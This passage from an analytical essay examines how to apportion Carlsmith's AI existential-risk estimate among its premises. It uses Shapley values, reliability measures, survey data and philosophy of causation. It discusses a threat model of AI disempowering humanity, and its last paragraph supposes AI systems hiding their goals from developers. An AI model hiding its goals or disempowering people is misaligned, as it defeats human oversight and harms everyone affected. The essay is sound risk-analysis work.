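- Improvement potential is the gain from making a component perfect, the last column of the table.
- Criticality importance divides that gain by the system's probability of failure. For alignment difficulty this is 7.7/94.9, or 8.1%.
- Risk achievement worth compares the probability of failure when a component has certainly failed with its current value. All components of a series system tie, because any one of them can stop it.

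Perfect components don't exist, so Rausand also describes a "credible improvement potential", which uses the best reliability that engineers could realistically achieve. Someone trying to prevent a catastrophe would instead consider how far each premise's probability could realistically be lowered. Suppose policy could lower the probability of the incentives premise from 80% to 50%, while research could lower that of the alignment-difficulty premise from 40% to 30%. The first change would lower the estimate by 1.9 percentage points and the second by 1.3, although alignment difficulty has twice the slope. These reductions are invented, but a real comparison would need estimates of the same kind.

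Birnbaum's measure can also be used more modestly, to decide which inputs to refine, and this use suits Carlsmith's estimate better. Rausand suggests starting with rough inputs, calculating the measure for each component, and then spending most of the available time finding better data for the components that score highest. With Carlsmith's figures, those would be alignment difficulty and disempowerment.

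The Shapley value from certainty is closely related to these measures, because the integral used to calculate it is the average of a premise's Birnbaum measure as the other premises fall in step from 100% to Carlsmith's figures.

Reliability theorists used the Shapley value before anyone pointed out the connection. *Variance Allocation and Shapley Value* (2016) traces this use to Barlow and Proschan's 1975 index, which is the probability that a particular component's failure causes the whole system to fail.

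### Which premise is the most uncertain?

The slope measures how far the estimate would move if a premise changed, but not how likely the premise is to change. Suppose an argument has one premise firmly at 40% and another at 80%, and more research is equally likely to move the second to 60% or 100%. The product would then be either 24% or 40%. The 40% premise accounts for 79% of the shortfall from certainty, but all the uncertainty about the product comes from the 80% premise.

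Statisticians usually measure uncertainty by the variance, the average squared distance from the mean. Here the product is always 8 points from its mean of 32%, so the variance is 64 squared points. If several inputs are uncertain and independent, with means mᵢ and variances sᵢ², the variance of their product is

Var(product) = ∏ (mᵢ² + sᵢ²) − ∏ mᵢ².

This holds because the average of a product of independent quantities is the product of their averages, and the same goes for their squares. Writing rᵢ for sᵢ²/mᵢ², the variance of an input relative to its squared mean, gives a simpler form:

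Var(product) / ∏ mᵢ² = ∏ (1 + rᵢ) − 1.

If the estimates of the premises are independent, their relative variances combine like compound interest rates to give the relative variance of the conclusion, just as the odds against each premise combine to give the odds against the conclusion. The uncertainties therefore interact, so dividing the variance among the premises also requires a rule.

### Shapley effects

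In 2014 the statistician Art Owen (not the game theorist Guillermo Owen) proposed using the Shapley value to divide the variance of a result among its inputs. The total for a set of inputs is the variance they explain, which is the variance of the best prediction of the result from those inputs alone. *Shapley effects for global sensitivity analysis* (Song, Nelson and Staum, 2016) named the resulting values Shapley effects and extended the analysis to dependent inputs.

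The two most common alternatives are first-order and total effects. An input's first-order effect is the variance it explains alone, while its total effect also includes its interactions with other inputs. Suppose the 40% premise in the example is uncertain too, and could be 20% or 60%. The four possible products are 12%, 20%, 36% and 60%, with a variance of 336 squared points. The 80% premise explains 64 of these alone, the 40% premise explains 256, and the remaining 16 come from their interaction.

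| Premise | First-order effect | Total effect | Shapley effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80%, could be 60% or 100% | 19.0% | 23.8% | 21.4% |
| 40%, could be 20% or 60% | 76.2% | 81.0% | 78.6% |
| Sum | 95.2% | 104.8% | 100% |

First-order effects leave out the interaction, while total effects count it twice, once for each premise. The Shapley effect gives half of it to each premise. Owen and Prieur (2016), in *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs*, note that for independent inputs the Shapley effect lies between the first-order and total effects.

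Applying this to Carlsmith's estimate requires an assumption about how uncertain each premise is. Suppose each premise's probability is equally likely to be 10 percentage points higher or lower than his estimate, except for catastrophe, where the difference is 5 points. The standard deviation of the product is then 2.3 points. Alignment difficulty and disempowerment each account for 32.5% of the variance, timelines and high-impact failures for 12.6% each, incentives for 8.3% and catastrophe for 1.5%.

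Those effects resemble the shares from certainty only because the assumed ranges are nearly equal. If the probability of the incentives premise could instead be 60% or 100%, that premise would tie with the two 40% premises at 26.2% each, because only the proportional change matters, and 20 points is the same proportion of 80% as 10 points is of 40%.

The shares from certainty are also Shapley effects, but for a different kind of uncertainty. Let the inputs be the premises, each independently true or false, and let the result be 1 if they are all true and 0 otherwise. The relative variance of a premise with probability p is then (1 − p)/p, which is the odds against it. The variance formula becomes the formula for the odds against the conclusion, multiplied by P², so alignment difficulty again gets 29.5%. That figure describes uncertainty about whether the premises are true. Carlsmith's six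 numbers contain no information about the uncertainty over which probabilities to give them.

Like explanations of machine learning models, Shapley effects can give credit to an input that the formula never uses if it is correlated with one that the formula does use. In a two-input example from Owen and Prieur, an unused input that has a correlation of ρ with the used one is credited with ρ²/2 of the variance, or 32% if ρ is 0.8.

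*Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs* (2017) compares Shapley effects with an approach that reports separate "full" and "independent" indices for each input. Correlation among the premises is hard to avoid, because a forecaster who became more worried about deceptive AI would probably assign higher probabilities to both alignment difficulty and disempowerment.

### Froolow's survey

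The best-known attempt to study uncertainty in Carlsmith's model is *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, a 2022 essay by a health economist who writes as Froolow. He surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk, 14 of whom described themselves as experts to some degree. His questions dropped the 2070 deadline and assumed that someone invents advanced AI. He also excluded misuse by adding the premise that nobody deliberately gives the AI a catastrophic task.

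| Premise in the survey | All respondents | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Strong incentives to build and use the systems | 97.2% | 95.1% |
| Alignment is much harder | 72.8% | 75.6% |
| Nobody deliberately gives the AI a catastrophic task | 62.5% | 69.3% |
| The AI gains the power to do great damage | 85.1% | 85.9% |
| Its power grows until humanity is disempowered | 57.0% | 75.9% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% | 91.1% |
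| Product | 18.7% | 29.6% |

Froolow then borrowed a method that Sandberg, Drexler and Ord used in 2018 to study the number of alien civilisations. For each of 5,000 simulations, he drew one respondent's answer to each question at random and multiplied the six answers. He summarised the simulations with the geometric mean of odds, which averages the logarithms of the odds and converts the result back into a probability. This mean was about 1.6%, less than a tenth of the 18.7% from multiplying the average answers. The risk was below 3% in just over half of the simulations and 50% or more in about 5%.

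The gap arises because low draws affect the product more than high ones do. Four draws of 60% and one of 10% give a product of 1.3%, and even a sixth draw of 100% would leave it there.

To find out which premise mattered most, Froolow compared the answers in simulations with a risk below 3% with those in simulations with a risk above 35%. The answers about deliberate misuse and disempowerment best distinguished the two groups. He set misuse aside, because an AI that someone orders to destroy humanity isn't out of control, and concluded that researchers could learn more by studying disempowerment than by studying any other premise. The ranking isn't very secure, because the essay's own summary lists a different question, whether alignment turns out to be easy, as the best early differentiator.

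He also wrote that disempowerment "appears to drive almost all of the difference" between the experts' result and the full sample's. "Most" would be more accurate, since disempowerment accounts for 62% of the gap on the log scale and the misuse premise for another 23%.

### Objections to mixing the answers

Drawing the answer for each premise separately treats a respondent's answers as independent of each other. A commenter on the essay imagined one forecaster who gives all six premises 10% and another who gives them all 99%. Their overall estimates are one in a million and 94%, which average to 47%. Mixing their answers produces 64 equally likely combinations, 62 of which neither forecaster believes, and the average estimate across all 64 is 2.6%.

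In reply to another comment, Froolow multiplied each respondent's own answers together without mixing in other respondents' answers. The geometric mean of odds rose from 1.6% to about 2.3%, and the ordinary mean rose from about 9.6% to 17.3%. Real respondents' answers were therefore much less correlated than the imaginary pair's, but still correlated enough that mixing cut the ordinary mean nearly in half.

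A second dispute was about which average to use. Suppose you win a bet only if two coins both land heads. One is fair, and the other is equally likely to be a coin that lands heads 2% of the time or one that does so 98% of the time. Your probability of winning is either 1% or 49%, and you should bet as if it were 25%, the ordinary mean. The geometric mean of odds gives 9%, which would lead you to turn down good bets. Froolow considered the geometric mean the better summary of his survey, but agreed there was a case for the ordinary mean and thought the whole distribution more informative than either.

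The geometric mean is a defensible way to combine several people's forecasts of one event. But if the distribution represents one person's uncertainty about the right probability, that person's overall probability is the ordinary mean, and 1.6% is not the survey's estimate of the risk.

The distribution also shows only where respondents disagree, and people can disagree widely about a question that no feasible research would settle. The value of studying disempowerment depends on how much the findings would change people's answers, which Froolow's survey didn't measure.

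### Carlsmith's model in Analytica

A team working on models of AI risk later built an interactive version of Carlsmith's argument in Analytica, a program for modelling decisions under uncertainty. Users can enter their own six probabilities or choose those given by Open Philanthropy's reviewers. The model can also replace each probability with a distribution as wide as the spread of the reviewers' answers.

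The team's published account doesn't rank the premises by how much they contribute to the uncertainty, but it describes some of these distributions. The one for timelines is almost flat, while the one for catastrophe is concentrated close to 100%. The timelines premise might therefore rank much higher by its Shapley effect than by its 15.3% share of the shortfall. Part of the spread for timelines would reflect uncertainty about when AI will arrive, which can be resolved by waiting.

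The model also reproduces Froolow's result and shows what causes it. When the team kept Carlsmith's figures as the medians and widened the distributions around them, the median risk fell from 5% to about 0.75%. The mean barely moved. For two uncertain probabilities x and y,

mean(xy) = mean(x) × mean(y) + cov(x, y),

where cov(x, y) is the covariance, which is zero if x and y are independent. So if the means of the premises stay the same, extra independent uncertainty leaves the mean of the product unchanged. The team concluded that the apparent fall in risk is an illusion for anyone whose question is how likely the catastrophe is. It is real for the question about aliens, because Sandberg and colleagues wanted the probability that the number of other civilisations is below one, and that does rise as the distribution spreads out.

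The direction of the effect also depends on the model's structure. If survival requires several things to go right, as Soares argues, the same extra uncertainty lowers the median chance of survival. The team thought forecasters should be unsure which structure is right and suggested building both, but its model contains only Carlsmith's.

In a later essay, Froolow changed the structure of Carlsmith's model. Carlsmith's chain of premises leaves out timing, so it can't represent a solution to alignment that arrives before the catastrophe and prevents it. Froolow turned the model into a race between an AI catastrophe, a lasting solution to alignment and unrelated disasters, and ran it thousands of times with survey answers. The risk from out-of-control AI fell from 9.8% to 6.7%. Lowering the probability of disempowerment from 40% to about 27% would reduce Carlsmith's estimate by the same proportion.

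## Whether any share says which premise drives the conclusion

Alignment difficulty accounts for 29.5% of the shortfall, a sixth of the risk when the baseline treats every premise as false, and −11.6% of the gap between Carlsmith's estimate and the superforecasters' on the log scale. All three figures are correct, and they differ because each is a share of a different total. Someone who says that alignment difficulty "drives" the estimate may mean its share of any of these totals, or something else.

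### Five meanings of "drives"

Someone who says a premise drives the conclusion may mean that the conclusion needs the premise, which is close to how Thorstad uses the verb. They may instead mean that the premise holds the estimate down, explains why two people's estimates differ, or accounts for most of the uncertainty about the answer. A research funder might mean that learning about the premise would change the estimate most. The table pairs each meaning with a suitable measure.

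| What "drives" means | Suitable measure | Result for Carlsmith's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| The conclusion needs the premise | Fall in the estimate if the premise were false | 5.1 points for every premise |
| The premise holds the estimate down | Shapley share from certainty | Alignment difficulty and disempowerment lead, with about 30% each |
| The premise explains why two people differ | Shapley share of the gap between their estimates | Disempowerment, with nearly two thirds of the gap between him and the superforecasters |
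| The premise carries the uncertainty | Shapley effect | Unknown, because he gave no range for each probability |
| Learning about the premise would change the estimate most | Expected change from a particular piece of research | Depends on what research is possible |

The Shapley value is little use for the first meaning. When the baseline is that every premise is false, all premises get equal shares, so the shares depend only on the number of premises. If Carlsmith had added "2 + 2 = 4" to his six premises, it would get a seventh of the risk estimate, the same share as alignment difficulty.

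A premise's share is also a poor guide to what to study first, because that choice depends on how much a study could reveal. If the premises are independent and one study could completely settle the timelines premise, there is a 65% chance that the estimate would rise from 5.1% to 7.9% and a 35% chance that it would fall to zero. On average, it would move 3.6 points up or down.

Suppose the best available study of alignment difficulty is much weaker, with a two-thirds chance of a worrying result if the premise is true and a one-third chance if it is false. A worrying result would raise the premise's probability from 40% to 57%, and a reassuring one would lower it to 25%. The overall risk estimate would move by only 2.1 points on average. The timelines study would be the better choice by this measure, even though the timelines premise's share of the shortfall is only about half that of alignment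 difficulty.

### The case against apportioning

The objection to dividing a product among its factors is best known from arguments about heredity. According to CfEY's *Genetic Nurture* (2021), the neuroscientist Donald Hebb compared asking whether nature or nurture matters more for a trait to asking whether length or width matters more for the area of a rectangle. Carlsmith's estimate can be drawn as a rectangle inside a square with sides of 1. Its width is the product of the first three premises' probabilities, 20.8%, and its height is the product of the last three, 24.7%. The rectangle covers 5.1% of the square, and neither its width nor its height contributes more of that area than the other.

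The geneticist Richard Lewontin also argued, in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (2006, first published in 1974), that nobody can assign quantities to the causes of a single event if those causes interact. His example is two men building a wall. If each lays bricks, counting the bricks fairly measures what each contributed. If one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, comparing the volumes of mortar and brick would be absurd.

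Applied to a product estimate, the argument runs as follows:

1. The catastrophe that Carlsmith describes requires all six premises, so the product is zero if any of them has a probability of zero.
2. The effect of changing one premise therefore depends on the probabilities of the others.
3. A factor contributes a definite part of a result only if it produces some amount of that result itself, as each bricklayer does.
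4. No premise produces any of the 5.1% without the other five, so there is no fact about how much of it each one contributed.

The first two steps are arithmetic, but the third is open to dispute. In his 1988 paper *Apportioning Causal Responsibility*, the philosopher Elliott Sober conjectured instead that two causes are comparable only if they work through a common unit. For example, gravity and electricity both exert force on a particle, but a change of seed and a change of fertiliser have no common unit. The six premises seem to meet this condition because they are all probabilities.

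But a common unit isn't enough to compare how much two causes contributed, as Northcott (2005) argues in *Comparing apples with oranges*. In one of his examples, two lightning bolts strike a pool of chemicals at the same moment. One is more powerful, but it takes the energy of both to start a reaction. Their energies are easy to compare, yet neither bolt caused more of the reaction, because the reaction either happens or doesn't. In his reverse example, a small dog hears its owner call just as a gust of wind blows it towards the owner. The call and the gust have no common unit, but we can compare how far each one moves the dog.

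Northcott concludes that the test is whether at least one of the causes could produce some of the effect without the other. Carlsmith's premises fail this test for the same reason as the bolts. Although they have a common unit and different sizes, they do nothing separately. Northcott suggests calling such comparisons trivial instead of meaningless, because each cause gets full credit once the other is present. "Trivial" also fairly describes the equal shares that the premises get when the baseline is falsehood. The Shapley value would give each bolt half of the reaction, however much their energies differed.

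### The reply from a stated starting point

The best reply is that a share can divide the difference between the estimate and some stated alternative, rather than the 5.1% itself. Northcott also allows for this. Speech requires both a brain and vocal cords, so neither produces more of it. But a hoarse throat may weaken someone's speech slightly and a stroke may nearly destroy it, and comparing those two losses makes sense. Differences in the area of rectangles can likewise be attributed to length or width. Macmillan's textbook figure *A geometric analogy to heritability* shows one group of rectangles that differ in area because of their lengths and another group that differ because of their widths.

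Sober now takes a similar approach. Maxwell and Sober (2025), in *Comparing the Strengths of Two Causes of an Effect*, imagine a woman with lung cancer who smoked and inhaled asbestos for 30 years. Their zeroing-out test compares how much lower her risk would have been without the smoking or without the asbestos. Their adding-in test starts before either exposure and compares how much each would have raised her risk. Maxwell and Sober describe when the two tests agree.

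For premises, the result depends on what counts as zero. If zero means that a premise is false, all six premises tie on both tests, because zeroing out any one lowers the estimate by 5.1 points and adding in any one alone leaves it at zero. If zero means that a premise is certainly true, the two tests measure a premise's effect when it comes last in an order and when it comes first, and both rank alignment difficulty above timelines.

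The reply is even stronger on the log scale, because there it meets an exception that Lewontin allowed. He accepted that dividing up variation can reveal how causes work if their effects add, so that two genotypes differ by the same amount in every environment. The premises' halvings add in this way, so we can count how many belong to each premise, as we could with bricks.

Halvings measure how far the estimate falls below certainty. A premise's halvings show how far doubt about that premise lowers the conclusion's probability, not how much the premise supports the conclusion. A premise with no halvings is just as necessary as one with many.

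On the probability scale, even the missing part is hard to assign. The rectangle leaves 94.9% of the square empty. Of this, 19.6 percentage points are missing only because the rectangle is too narrow, and 15.7 only because it is too short. The other 59.6 points, nearly two thirds of the shortfall, are in the corner, where the rectangle is both too narrow and too short. The Shapley value splits that corner equally, which is a reasonable convention, but nothing about the rectangle requires it.

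So the reply succeeds for a claim such as "measured from certainty, alignment difficulty accounts for 30.9% of the halvings", which gives one premise's share of a stated difference. The easiest way to judge whether the claim also supports the word "drives" is to consider a case in which a premise comes true.

### What happens to the shares when a premise comes true

AI has advanced quickly since Carlsmith gave timelines 65% in 2021. To see how this could affect the shares, suppose everyone comes to agree that APS systems are feasible and that there are strong incentives to build them. The other four probabilities already assume both premises, so they can stay as they are.

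| Premise | Share of the shortfall, before | Share of the shortfall, after | Log share, before | Log share, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 15.3% | 0% | 14.5% | 0% |
| Incentives | 8.3% | 0% | 7.5% | 0% |
| Alignment difficulty | 29.5% | 38.8% | 30.9% | 39.6% |
| High-impact failures | 15.3% | 19.8% | 14.5% | 18.6% |
| Disempowerment | 29.5% | 38.8% | 30.9% | 39.6% |
| Catastrophe | 2.0% | 2.5% | 1.7% | 2.2% |

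The product of the six probabilities rises from 5.1% to 9.9% when two of the premises become certain. Those two premises then have shares of zero, and the other four have larger shares although nobody has learned anything about them. A premise's share also shrinks gradually as evidence for it accumulates. Raising the probability of the timelines premise only to 90% would raise the estimate from 5.1% to 7.1% and cut the premise's log share from 14.5% to 4.0%.

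The share from certainty assigned to timelines shrinks as that premise makes the catastrophe more likely. We should expect this of a measure of remaining doubt, but it would be very strange in a measure of the premise's contribution to the risk.

Other starting points give different answers for the same event. If the starting point is that every premise is false, timelines still accounts for one sixth of the risk, though that sixth has grown from 0.9 to 1.6 percentage points. If the starting point is Carlsmith's original figures, timelines accounts for 3.1 points of the 4.7-point rise and incentives for the other 1.6. The Shapley value therefore gives timelines a share of zero, one sixth or about two thirds, depending on the starting point.

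Lewontin described the same problem in genetics. Genes may account for very little of the variation in a trait because they hardly affect it, or because everyone in the population has the same version of a gene that affects it a great deal. Dividing up the variation can't distinguish these cases. Similarly, a premise that is certain gets a share of zero whether or not the argument needs it. The premise about timelines would get zero once it was certain, and so would "2 + 2 = 4", which the argument doesn't need.

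He also worried that people were making a practical mistake by treating the heritability of a trait, the proportion of its variation that genetic differences account for, as a guide to how little a change of environment could do. Even a trait with a heritability of 100% might change completely after a simple change in the environment. Shares from certainty can lead to a similar mistake. Suppose strong incentives are certain unless governments intervene, and a treaty could lower their probability to 50%. The treaty would halve the risk, from 9.9% to 4.9%, by acting on a premise whose share is zero. Alignment research would have to cut the probability of alignment difficulty from 40% to 20% to reduce the risk as much.

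### Are the premises causes?

Hebb, Lewontin and Northcott were discussing causes, and it isn't clear that Carlsmith's premises are causes. Some describe possible causes, since strong incentives could lead companies to build APS systems and high-impact failures could grow into disempowerment. But the premise about alignment difficulty compares two engineering tasks, and the last premise is a judgment about how bad the loss of power would be. In Carlsmith's wording, the disempowerment will "constitute" an existential catastrophe, so the catastrophe would not be a separate event that the disempowerment causes.

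Another difficulty is that some premises are causally linked. Maxwell and Sober assume in their lung cancer example that neither smoking nor asbestos exposure leads to the other, which is plausible. But the failures and disempowerment in Carlsmith's premises are successive stages of one process.

Philosophers also disagree about whether one cause of a particular event can be more of a cause than another. Baron, Beebee and colleagues (2025) argue in *How Much Did Each of the Authors of This Paper Causally Contribute* that it can't. They describe a fire that lightning started in a forest where a careless smoker might well have started one anyway. A measure based on necessity favours oxygen, because there could have been no fire without it. But forests always contain oxygen and seldom burn, so the lightning came much closer to being enough for a fire, and a measure based on sufficiency favours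 it instead.

All six premises are equally necessary, but alignment difficulty is closer to being sufficient than catastrophe is. Treating alignment difficulty as certain raises the estimate to 12.8%, compared with only 5.4% for catastrophe.

Baron and colleagues recommend directly naming the quantity that comes in degrees. If two people dump waste in a lake and most of one person's waste evaporates, we can say that the other person caused more pollution without adding that they were more of a cause. Similarly, a forecaster can say that doubt about disempowerment lowers the estimate by 1.32 halvings, without saying that it "drives" the conclusion.

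In reply, Illari, Lagnado and Kleinberg argue in *Degrees of Token Causality* (2026) that degrees of causation can be useful without a single correct measure. They cite a large body of psychological research in which people rate causes by degree, and do so consistently. For example, when winning a prize requires both rolling a six and tossing heads, people rate the six as the stronger cause. In general, when an outcome needs two causes, people give more credit to the less probable one, and when either would have been enough, they give more credit to the more probable one.

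Shapley shares measured from certainty agree with the first of these judgments. Rolling a six has a probability of one in six and flipping heads one in two, so the six accounts for 72% of the halvings and 68% of the shortfall. This agreement gives some psychological support for ranking the least probable premise first.

However, the people in these experiments were explaining a prize that someone had already won. They credited the roll of six because it was unlikely and happened anyway. Carlsmith was estimating the probability of a catastrophe that hasn't happened, and the low probability he gives alignment difficulty, 40%, is one of his main reasons for thinking it won't. If the catastrophe did happen, people might well call alignment difficulty its strongest cause. "Drives the conclusion" suggests a cause in this sense, while a share from certainty measures how much a premise lowers the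 estimate.

### How premises pass on their uncertainty

A logical approach avoids the question of causes. A claim's uncertainty is the probability that it is false. Adams and Levine, in *On the Uncertainties Transmitted from Premises to Conclusions in Deductive Inferences*, asked how uncertain a conclusion can be if it follows from uncertain premises. The conclusion's uncertainty can never exceed the sum of the premises' uncertainties. If the argument needs every premise, the conclusion's uncertainty can be as high as that sum, up to a maximum of 100%.

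The uncertainties of Carlsmith's six premises sum to 2.15, or 215%. As an upper limit on the conclusion's uncertainty, this rules nothing out, because no claim can be more than 100% uncertain. If these were the probabilities of six free-standing claims with unknown relations to each other, the probability that all six were true could be zero.

Redundancy can make such a limit informative. Suppose a telephone survey records each of 1,000 people as a Democrat, and each record has a 2% chance of being wrong. The uncertainties add up to 20, so the conclusion that all 1,000 are Democrats could have no chance of being true. But the conclusion that more than 900 are Democrats is false only if at least 100 records are wrong, so its uncertainty is at most 20%, even if the errors are related in the worst possible way. Carlsmith's conclusion lacks this redundancy because it is false if any one of its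 premises is false.

Adams and Levine give each premise a weight for how strongly the limit on the conclusion's uncertainty depends on it. A premise the argument needs has a weight of 1, and an irrelevant one has a weight of 0. All six of Carlsmith's premises have a weight of 1, while "2 + 2 = 4" would have a weight of 0. The weights therefore distinguish a needed premise from an irrelevant one even when both are certain and so have a share of zero, but they don't rank Carlsmith's six premises.

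The sum of 2.15 is technically flawed because Carlsmith's probabilities are conditional, and Adams and Levine excluded conditional claims from their analysis. Adams and Levine noted that the limit for conditional premises can involve a product of probabilities. No limit is needed for a complete chain like Carlsmith's, because the chain rule gives the exact answer, 5.1%.

It is also possible to restate the premises so that the theorem applies. Replace the premise about incentives with the claim "either APS systems are not feasible, or there are strong incentives to build them". This is false only if the systems are feasible and the incentives are weak, which has a probability of 13%. Treating the later premises in the same way gives these uncertainties:

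35% + 13% + 31.2% + 7.3% + 8.1% + 0.3% = 94.9%.

The limit now equals the shortfall because no two of the restated claims can be false together, so each premise's whole uncertainty counts toward the conclusion's. But these uncertainties are the successive reductions in Carlsmith's order, and a different order would require different claims. The theorem leaves no overlap to divide only because the wording of the claims already assigns it.

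If some premises can stand in for others, a conclusion can need a premise to a greater or lesser degree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) gives an example with four premises, p, q, r and s, and the conclusion "p, and at least one of q and r". Each premise is weighted by how much the conclusion needs it, so p has a weight of 1, q and r have one half each, and s has 0. The premises' uncertainties are 1/11, 2/11, 2/11 and 4/11. Their plain sum limits the conclusion's uncertainty to at most 9/11, and the weighted sum lowers that limit to 3/11.

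The Shapley value can handle this structure too. If the total is 1 when the conclusion follows from the premises present and 0 otherwise, p gets two thirds, q and r get one sixth each, and s gets nothing. Both methods rank p first, but p counts for twice as much as q by weight and four times as much by Shapley value. Carlsmith's argument would have a similar structure if a catastrophe required the other four premises but only one of strong incentives and hard alignment. Even then, how much the conclusion needed each premise would depend on the method.

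### Shares as a guide to debate and research

Shares can be useful without showing which premise drives a conclusion. Carlsmith mainly hoped to set out the arguments in a way that would help people debate them, rather than to promote a particular number. Dividing the gap between two estimates serves that purpose well. For example, Carlsmith and a superforecaster would do better to discuss disempowerment than timelines, where the superforecasters were already more worried than he was.

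Illari and colleagues make a similar case for degrees of causation in science, where researchers often have too many causes to consider. One map of the influences on obesity has 108 factors and about 300 links between them, which is little help without some idea of which factors matter most.

The probabilities of the six premises already show which one has the largest share, so the Shapley calculation adds only the sizes of the shares. It is more useful for a tree like Robins's, where the effect of a claim is hard to judge by eye.

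A premise can also account for a large share of a gap that more evidence wouldn't close. For example, better forecasts of AI progress wouldn't settle the disagreement over the catastrophe premise, because that disagreement is partly ethical.

Adams and Levine suggested that people who care mainly about a conclusion should take the most care in investigating the premises with the largest weights. But they added that making one premise more certain may change the probabilities of the others, which fixed weights don't allow for. For instance, a study showing that AI systems routinely hide their goals from developers would raise the probability of alignment difficulty. It would probably also raise the probabilities of high-impact failures and disempowerment, because hidden goals would be harder to notice and correct after deployment. The study could therefore change the estimate much more than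 you would expect from the share or slope of alignment difficulty.
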